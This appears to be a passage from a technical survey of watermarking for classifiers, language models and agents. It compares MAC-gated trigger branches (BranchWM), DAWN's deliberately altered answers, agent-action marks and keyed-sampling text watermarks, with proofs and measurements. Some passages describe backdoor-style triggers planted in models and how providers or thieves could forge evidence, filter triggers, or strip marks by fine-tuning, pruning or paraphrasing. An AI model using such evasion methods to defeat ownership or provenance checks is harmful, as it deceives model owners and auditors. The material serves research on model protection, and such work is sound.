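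The MAC's expected tag changes with every prompt, whereas the checksum that Goldwasser and colleagues started from has a single secret pattern that a whole class of inputs might happen to match. If all the pictures from some camera had zeros in their last bits, for example, each picture would pass the MAC check only if its own tag were all zeros.

Zou and colleagues found that an agent watermark has less room for its tag. Their triggers are realistic task requests, with the tag encoded in details such as a date, a budget or a quantity. They tested combinations of tag length and available space, and the false-activation rate depended on the smaller of the two. With room for only 14 bits, they measured a rate of 5.0 × 10⁻⁵, while theory predicts 2⁻¹⁴, or 6.1 × 10⁻⁵. They ran 10,000 trials per combination and tested four tag lengths with 14 bits of room, so the measured rate probably comes from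 two activations in 40,000 trials, compared with a predicted 2.4.

A false activation rate of 2⁻¹⁴ would reduce a model's accuracy by about 0.006 percentage points, too little for any ordinary test to detect. But a service with a million requests a day would send about 61 of them down the wrong path, and an agent on the wrong path might make real bookings. With 32 bits or more, Zou and colleagues saw no false activations.

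### A hash, a MAC or a signature

Zhao and colleagues compared and timed three kinds of cryptographic tool for recognising triggers. ECDSA is a widely used signature scheme, and FALCON is a newer one designed to withstand quantum computers.

| Tool | Time | Relative to the hash | What the API has to store | Who can make triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-512 (hash) | 0.0114 ms | 1 | Nothing secret | Anyone who knows the design |
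| MAC | 0.014 ms | 1.2 | The secret key | Anyone with the secret key |
| FALCON (signature) | 0.060 ms | 5.3 | A public key | Only the holder of the private key |
| ECDSA (signature) | 0.74 ms | 64.7 | A public key | Only the holder of the private key |

A plain hash is the fastest option and would preserve accuracy as well as a MAC, because ordinary queries would match it just as rarely. But it has no key, so anyone who learns the design can compute a trigger, and the proof against a deliberate observer fails.

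A signature gives the strongest separation, because the API never holds anything that could make a trigger. It is probably fast enough for a language model, although Zhao and colleagues rejected it as too slow for a real service. By their own timings, ECDSA takes 0.74 ms per check, or about 12 minutes of processor time per million queries, compared with about 14 seconds for the MAC. A large language model needs far more than 12 minutes to generate a million replies. Speed matters more for a small image classifier, which may classify an image in a few milliseconds.

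A better reason for choosing a MAC is that its code is shorter. An ML-DSA signature has 19,360 bits, which would add more than 1,200 tokens to a prompt if written as random tokens, or 19,360 if written as natural-looking text at one bit per token. Long codes are also slow to read out of a picture. When Ngo and colleagues hid a signature of this size in ImageNet pictures, decoding the picture and its signature took up to 25.8 times as long as running ResNet-18. They expect parallel decoding to cut this considerably.

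The main drawback of a MAC is that the service needs the same secret key as the owner. This is not a problem in Zhao and colleagues' setting, where the owner runs the service. A MAC would be a worse choice for a model that customers run on their own machines, because anyone who extracted the key from the software could make triggers. Zhao and colleagues note that other unforgeable tools can replace the MAC, so the owner of such a model could use a signature and accept longer triggers.

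### Triggers and evidence that read like ordinary text

A provider can easily spot the gibberish at the end of a simple trigger and filter it out by perplexity, because a language model assigns it a very low probability. A fixed sentence announcing the owner is even easier to find and remove. Zhao and colleagues examine what a provider could do after spotting a trigger.

A provider that sells cheap model B as A could forward only the triggers to the real A and pass on the evidence, so that the test appears to confirm its claim. If it has no access to A, it could try to forge the evidence. A provider that sells A as its own model could send the triggers to another cheap model, or erase the evidence from A's reply. In either case, refusing one strange query would look reasonable, but refusing every trigger would be suspicious.

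The improved version borrows techniques from text watermarking. The owner's language model makes a trigger by continuing the prompt. Before each new token, a hash of the previous token splits the vocabulary into two halves, and the next bit of the tag determines which half the new token must come from. Within that half, the model picks as usual. For the bird-feeder prompt, the result begins "A little bird flew in". To read the tag, Detect repeats the hashing and finds which half each token belongs to, without needing to run the language model.

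Prove also changes the evidence, adjusting the reply while the model writes it instead of replacing it. At each token, a hash selects a few bits of the owner's copyright information. These bits determine one group of tokens in the vocabulary, and Prove raises the scores of that group by δ. The reply still answers the prompt, with a slight preference for certain words. The owner recovers the information from the pattern of preferences over the whole reply, and this pattern can survive some insertions, deletions and replacements.

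A provider might also cheat by saving the evidence from an earlier test and returning it when a similar trigger arrives. To prevent this, Zhao and colleagues compute a second MAC from the trigger's tag and use it to seed the hashes, so that the evidence for one trigger doesn't fit another. They also suggest putting a timestamp in the evidence.

The proof about ordinary queries still holds after these changes, because a query still activates the branch only if it carries a valid tag. Any long enough ordinary text now decodes to a string of bits, since each token falls into one half or the other, but that string is a valid tag only with probability 2⁻ⁿ, as before. The altered word preferences apply only in the forensic state, and customers don't see them.

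What the improvements add is a better chance that the test works when a provider is trying to defeat it. The proof doesn't cover this, and there are evident limits:

- A natural-looking trigger with a 512-bit tag is 512 tokens long, so the scheme suits only models that accept long prompts.
- The text is machine-written, and software that detects machine-written text might catch it. Zhao and colleagues reply that such software also flags genuine customers. If it wrongly flagged 1% of a million daily queries, the provider would turn away or mishandle 10,000 of them a day.
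- Few real customers send a short story and ask nothing about it. A provider could look for odd queries as well as odd text.

### Measurements and later designs

The preprint presents a proof, timings and a few sample triggers as evidence, but no accuracy experiment. That omission matters less than it would for a trained watermark, because testing BranchWM on ordinary queries would only check its software.

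Zou and colleagues tested this by sending 10,000 ordinary tasks through their detector, and none activated the branch. On that evidence alone, the true activation rate could be as high as 0.03%, so the proof gives far more assurance than the test. They also had agents carry out 300 tasks in three subject areas, and another language model judged the results. The pass rate is the share of tasks in which the reply did what the user asked.

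| Agent | Data tasks | Business tasks | Social tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 62% | 60% | 71% |
| AgentWM | 55% | 51% | 63% |
| AgentMark | 56% | 50% | 59% |
| LoRo-Mark | 62% | 60% | 71% |

Two earlier designs, AgentWM and AgentMark, hide the mark in the agent's ordinary choices. AgentWM makes the agent favour some tool-call sequences over equivalent ones, while AgentMark uses a sampling method designed to leave the overall distribution of the agent's actions unchanged. Over all 300 tasks, AgentWM lowered the pass rate by 8.0 points and AgentMark by 9.3. The standard error of each difference is about 4 points if the runs are independent, so the drops are probably real, but their size is uncertain.

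LoRo-Mark's scores equal the unmarked agent's in every column and on the three other measures. Two separate runs of an agent that makes random choices would seldom match this exactly, so Zou and colleagues either fixed the randomness or scored the same outputs twice. The comparison only needed to confirm that their software leaves ordinary requests alone, and it did.

Their setting, which they call agent repackaging, is close to BranchWM's second kind of fraud. A provider puts its own name on somebody else's agent and edits the steps it shows users, so LoRo-Mark's evidence is a sequence of actions. After a valid trigger, the secret key scrambles the order of the possible actions at each step, and the next bits of the owner's message determine which action the agent takes. With 64 possible actions, each step carries six bits. A message of 104 bits, repeated three times, takes 52 steps, and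 the owner decodes it by majority vote.

When Zou and colleagues replaced a tenth of the actions at random, the owner recovered the message in 88% of trials. With a fifth replaced, recovery fell to 33.6%. Repeating the message seven times raised it to 91.25%, but the test then took 122 steps. Making trained watermarks more durable often reduced accuracy on the primary task, whereas repeating BranchWM's message lengthens the owner's test without reducing performance for ordinary users.

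The number of marks is no longer limited by the network's capacity either. In a usage-tracking experiment, Ngo and colleagues simulated 100 customers, each with a copy of the model and a separate key. All the copies used the same 100 handwritten digits as triggers, but each key produced different secret labels. Every CIFAR-10 copy gave all 100 of its own labels. On average, a copy matched 10.04% of another customer's labels, about what chance predicts for ten classes, and the closest match between any two customers was 23%.

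An API owner could do the same by giving each application provider a key, or by including the provider's name in the copyright information. If the API checked every query against 1,000 keys with 128-bit tags, the chance of any accidental match in 10¹² queries would be about 3 × 10⁻²⁴. By contrast, a thousand separate marks trained into one network would compete for its weights, as experiments with Merkle-Sign and language-model fingerprints showed.

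## What the proof does not cover

BranchWM's proof covers an observer who can only send queries to a service that the owner runs. It does not cover theft of the model. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the branch, and one who trains a substitute on the service's answers gets a model that has no branch.

### Theft of the weights

BranchWM's check is part of the software around the model and leaves the weight files unchanged, so someone who steals only those files gets a model with no watermark. A hosting company licensed to run the model on its own machines could also leave the check out. In either case, the owner's triggers get ordinary replies, as they would from an unrelated model.

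Building the check into the model file would not help much. Goldwasser and colleagues used the Cook–Levin theorem from complexity theory to keep triggers unforgeable even for someone who can read the whole model. But instead of forging a trigger, that person can look for the part of the structure that stands out and remove it, as Zhao and colleagues point out. This takes no data or retraining and leaves the host model at full accuracy.

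A trained watermark is harder to remove because it is stored in the same weights the model uses for its ordinary task. Removing it takes data and computing time and often lowers accuracy slightly, though Lukas and colleagues removed every watermark they tested. A trained watermark makes stealing the weights riskier, but it doesn't guarantee that the owner can prove the theft.

In BranchWM's defense, its setting excludes leaked weights, since the owner sells access to the model and keeps the files. An owner who fears a leak can combine a trained mark in the weights with a MAC check around the service. The two don't interfere, because the check does not involve the weights. The proof then shows only that the check adds no further loss to any accuracy loss from the trained mark.

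### Why a substitute carries no trace of the branch

Zhao and colleagues say that their lossless property "contradicts" defence against model extraction. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The thief trains the substitute on queries and the service's answers to them. *Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark* (2026) makes the same point about distillation in general: the student never sees the owner's key and copies none of the weights, so any mark it inherits must travel through the outputs.
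2. A defence therefore needs a pattern in those answers that the substitute can learn.
3. BranchWM marks an answer only if the query carries a valid tag, and a thief without the key cannot produce one.
4. If the thief's queries did reach marked answers, the branch would be responding to people without the key, and the service would no longer be lossless.

The conclusion can be made exact. Let S be a substitute trained on q answers from the marked service, and S₀ one trained in the same way on answers from the unmarked service. Let T be any test that the owner might run on a suspect model using the key k. With an n-bit tag that looks random without the key,

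|Pr[T accepts S] − Pr[T accepts S₀]| ≤ Pr[some query activates the branch] ≈ q/2ⁿ.

Unless a query activates the branch, the thief's training data has the same distribution whether or not the service is marked, and it does not depend on k. For a million queries and a 128-bit tag, the probability that any query activates the branch is at most about 3 × 10⁻³³. Beyond that margin, no test can recognise S as a copy of the marked service any better than it recognises S₀.

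This holds for any mark that leaves ordinary answers unchanged. But losslessness requires only that nobody *without the key* can detect a change. This distinction hardly matters for a classifier that always gives the same label to the same picture, because an observer could notice if an appreciable share of the labels were altered. A language model picks its words partly at random, so its owner can mark every long reply without an observer noticing.

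### When the key steers the sampling

*Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) treats text as a string of bits, each of which the model sets to 1 with some probability p. An ordinary sampler draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if u ≤ p. The watermarked sampler does the same, except that it derives u from a secret key. If u looks random, the bit is still 1 with probability p, so the text follows the same distribution as the ordinary sampler's.

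The owner, who can recompute u, gives each bit a score:

score = ln(1/u) if the bit is 1, and ln(1/(1 − u)) if it is 0.

Each bit of text written without the key scores 1 on average. A bit of marked text scores 1 + H ln 2 on average, where H is the bit's entropy, a measure of how unpredictable it is. A bit as unpredictable as a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1, so 1,000 such bits would score about 1,693 in total if marked and 1,000 if not. The standard deviation of the unmarked total is only about 32.

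If every reply used the same values of u, a user could find the pattern by asking the same question repeatedly. Christ and colleagues' scheme therefore begins each reply with truly random sampling until the opening contains enough entropy to be unique. It then computes the remaining values of u from that opening with a pseudorandom function, a keyed function whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. The detector tries each possible opening in turn.

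The proof shows that no efficient observer can tell the marked model from the original, even if the observer can send any prompts to both. The quality of the text therefore does not fall by any measure such an observer could compute. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which secure signatures also require.

Short or predictable replies can't carry such a mark. Christ and colleagues show that if a scheme marked replies with at most t bits of entropy, an observer could detect it with a number of queries exponential in t. The reply "Paris" to a question about the capital of France has almost no entropy, and a fixed label from an image classifier has none. Even with unpredictable text, their detector at a security parameter of 128 requires a score 128 standard deviations above the average, which takes about 34,000 fair-coin bits.

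### Whether a substitute inherits the mark

A thief who trains on this text collects marked data, so Zhao and colleagues' second step no longer rules out a defence. But the substitute still has to learn the pattern, which the construction makes nearly impossible because the values of u after a new opening are unrelated to those that shaped the training text. If a substitute regularly produced marked text after openings of its own, one could distinguish the pseudorandom function from a truly random one by running the thief's training and applying the detector, which would contradict the function's security.

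The owner's detector can still find the mark if the substitute has memorised a training reply, repeating its opening word for word and continuing as it did. Losslessness and extraction defence therefore do not always conflict, but an undetectable text mark gives the owner little more than a way to recognise copied passages.

Marks with a weaker guarantee do pass to substitutes. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, tested two. In the first, by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, a hash of the last k tokens selects a "green" part of the vocabulary, and the sampler raises the scores of those tokens. This changes how often the model uses each word. The second, by Aaronson and Kirchner, uses the key and the last k tokens to compute a number R between 0 and 1 for every candidate token, and picks the token with the highest value of

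R^(1/p),

where p is the model's probability for that token. Suppose "glad" has a probability of 0.6 and R = 0.5, and "happy" has 0.4 and R = 0.7. The values are 0.315 and 0.410, so the sampler writes "happy". Averaged over all keys, it would still write "glad" 60% of the time.

Most of the experiments used the green-list mark with k = 2. Llama-2-chat, an open model with seven billion parameters, generated 100,000 instructions with answers. The researchers then fine-tuned the older Llama-1 on mixtures of marked and unmarked examples. The p-value is the probability that a model not trained on marked text would produce a result at least this strong.

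| What the owner can use | Marked share of training data | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| The substitute's probabilities and the marked text it trained on | 1% | Below 10⁻³⁰ |
| The substitute's replies and the marked text it trained on | 1% | Below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| The substitute's probabilities only | 5% | Below 10⁻⁵ |
| The substitute's replies only | 10% | Below 10⁻⁵ |

The usual text detector doesn't work on the substitute's output, because the trace is too faint. Sander and colleagues prompted the substitute with marked text, to give it contexts like those in its training data, and scored hundreds of thousands of tokens. They also counted each combination of context and token only once and skipped contexts that appeared in the prompt. Without these precautions, the test on replies gave a model that had not been trained on marked text an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰, wrongly flagging it with apparent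 near-certainty.

How well the mark transfers depends heavily on k. For the next table, the substitute trained only on marked text, and the owner scored 30,000 tokens from its replies. The entries are calculated from the average logarithm of the p-value.

| Scheme | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 10⁻⁴³·⁷ | 10⁻¹⁰·² | 10⁻¹·⁴ |
| Aaronson and Kirchner | 10⁻⁴⁷·² | 10⁻¹⁸·⁴ | 10⁻²·⁸ |

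When the window is short, the same contexts recur often in the training data, and the substitute model learns which words follow them. Contexts recur less with a window of four tokens, and the green-list evidence is then too weak to accuse anyone. Christ and colleagues' scheme would continue this trend past the last column of the table, because its openings practically never recur.

The repetition that lets the substitute learn the mark also gives an observer without the key a pattern to look for, so *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025) classes both schemes as detectable. For text, making a mark undetectable without the key therefore conflicts with making it learnable by a substitute. A detectable mark need not harm quality. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) alternates between two keys so that the same prompt can give different replies. It reports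 preserved accuracy on 12 benchmarks, no perceptible difference in 6,000 human comparisons, and a mark that passes to models trained on the output.

Services already use keyed sampling. Google's Gemini uses a scheme called SynthID, and Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says that Claude models launched in the EU from 2 August 2026 will have machine-readable marking. When Claude has several equally natural ways to complete a sentence, a secret key helps determine which one it uses, according to Free Press Journal.

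Even a clear trace in a substitute model shows only that its training data included marked text. Its developer might have gathered that text from the web, or bought it from annotators who used a chatbot without saying so. A thief can also weaken the evidence by fine-tuning the model again on human-written text, which raised the p-value from about 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸ in Sander and colleagues' 2024 experiments.

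Christ and colleagues prove that a thief can collect text free of any undetectable watermark by requesting one token at a time, if the service lets users specify how a reply begins. They estimated that an 8,000-token reply from GPT-4 would cost $960 this way at 2023 prices, instead of $0.48.

### DAWN: wrong answers on purpose

An image classifier doesn't choose words at random, so a watermark can't be hidden in that choice. Zhao and colleagues suggest that an owner worried about extraction give up some performance, as Szyller, Marchal and colleagues (2019) do in *DAWN*. DAWN changes a small share of a service's answers so that anyone who trains a substitute model on them also gives it a backdoor.

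For each query, DAWN computes a 256-bit HMAC from a secret key and the input. The first 128 bits determine whether DAWN alters the answer, and the rest determine how it shuffles the highest class probabilities. The same picture always gets the same answer, so a thief can't expose the altered answers by repeating a query or switching accounts. Another step is meant to treat near-identical pictures the same way.

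The owner sets the share r by dividing the number of altered answers needed as proof by the number of queries a thief needs for a usable substitute. Szyller and colleagues assumed a million customers, each with a separate registered mark, and required a false-alarm risk below 2⁻⁶⁴ after testing all of them. If half the altered answers must reappear in the substitute, meeting that limit takes 109 altered answers with ten classes and 27 with 256. They then ran two published extraction attacks, one using mostly synthetic pictures on the three small networks and the other using natural pictures on the three large ones.

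| Classifier | Thief's queries | Share altered | Service's accuracy | Altered answers the substitute reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small | 25,600 | 0.426% | 99.1% → 98.7% | 100% |
| Road signs, small | 25,520 | 0.184% | 91.7% → 91.5% | 98.2% |
| CIFAR-10, small | 160,000 | 0.068% | 84.6% → 84.5% | 71.2% |
| Road signs, large | 100,000 | 0.047% | 98.1% → 98.1% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, large | 100,000 | 0.109% | 94.7% → 94.6% | 100% |
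| Caltech-256, large | 100,000 | 0.027% | 74.4% → 74.4% | 93.5% |

All six substitutes passed the 50% threshold, far above what chance would give. The owner chooses how much accuracy the service loses, so the loss is not an estimate that random variation between training runs could hide. It also affects honest customers, since DAWN does not distinguish them from thieves. On the large CIFAR-10 classifier, a customer who sends a million pictures gets about 1,090 altered answers, of which some 1,030 would have been right. The classifier would get about 53,000 wrong even without these changes. The added errors may be acceptable for sorting holiday photographs, but deliberately giving wrong answers about medical scans is hard to defend.

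DAWN does not meet the formal definition of losslessness, however small the share of answers it changes. An observer who could also query the unaltered CIFAR-10 classifier would find a changed answer after about 900 queries on average.

Szyller and colleagues found that a thief with unlimited natural data can remove the mark without losing accuracy, either by fine-tuning the substitute or by extracting a second substitute from it. Pruning also removes the mark but lowers accuracy. A thief can also spread the queries over many accounts, so that less of the mark can be tied to each one. For Caltech-256, the owner could still identify 35 colluding accounts by altering up to 1% of answers.

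The assumption that a thief takes every answer as true looks more doubtful now than it did in 2019. A thief with a second capable classifier could discard every picture on which the two models disagree. This would remove most of the altered answers, along with some correct ones.

Recent work applies DAWN's idea to language models. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) proposes rewriting a model's reasoning traces so that models trained on them inherit a mark. The rewriting should lower the accuracy of the original model and of those trained on its traces by a small margin at most. In *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), the mark passes through numerical scores, so even a model trained on another model's ratings, and none of its text, acquires it. The mark was still detectable after continued training, though targeted removal weakened it.

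### Short inputs, replays and filters

BranchWM also has practical limits in the setting it was built for. They don't affect accuracy for ordinary customers, but each can spoil the owner's test.

**Short inputs.** Even a 128-bit tag, written as natural-looking text, is too long for a service that accepts only a sentence or two. With a 32-bit tag, someone who sent a million guesses would have about a 0.02% chance of activating the branch. That chance is no longer negligible in the cryptographic sense, but the owner can limit failed attempts.

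A provider who has seen a trigger can replay it. Zhao and colleagues think this matters little in practice, and the owner can record each prompt and accept its trigger only once. Replaying old evidence is more serious, but the improved version addresses it with timestamps and trigger-specific evidence. These measures don't stop a provider who impersonates a better model from forwarding a fresh trigger to that model. The owner's billing records might expose such a provider, since it would be buying far fewer answers than it sells.

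**Filtering and tampering.** A provider that rejects queries that look machine-written loses genuine customers. Adding a word to the end of every query would do less harm and would still hide the tag from BranchWM, which checks for it at a fixed position. Zhao and colleagues reply that tampering with inputs may damage the provider's own service, but one harmless word probably wouldn't. The owner could counter the extra word by checking 100 possible end positions. With 128-bit tags, this raises the expected number of accidental matches in 10¹² queries only to about 3 × 10⁻²⁵ and takes roughly 1.4 milliseconds per query at the speed Zhao and colleagues measured. Paraphrasing every query would still defeat the test.

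### Four kinds of watermark compared

The table separates two forms of keyed sampling, because they differ in what a substitute inherits.

| Method | Accuracy cost | Kind of assurance | After theft of the weights | After extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained watermark | Usually under a point with unrelated triggers; up to nearly 18 points with triggers tied to the task | Measurement on test data | Present, but a determined thief can often remove it | Mostly lost with unrelated triggers; often kept with triggers tied to the task |
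| BranchWM | Negligible | Proof, if the MAC is secure and the owner runs the service | Lost | Lost |
| DAWN | 0.02 to 0.42 points in six tests | The owner sets the loss; experiments show that substitutes learn the mark | Lost | Kept in all six tests; removable with enough data |
| Keyed sampling, undetectable | None that an efficient observer can find | Proof, if one-way functions exist | Lost | Kept only in memorised passages |
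| Keyed sampling, short window | None measured for *TextSeal*; green lists alter word choice | Proof for single tokens in some schemes, tests for whole texts | Lost | Kept, more strongly the shorter the window |
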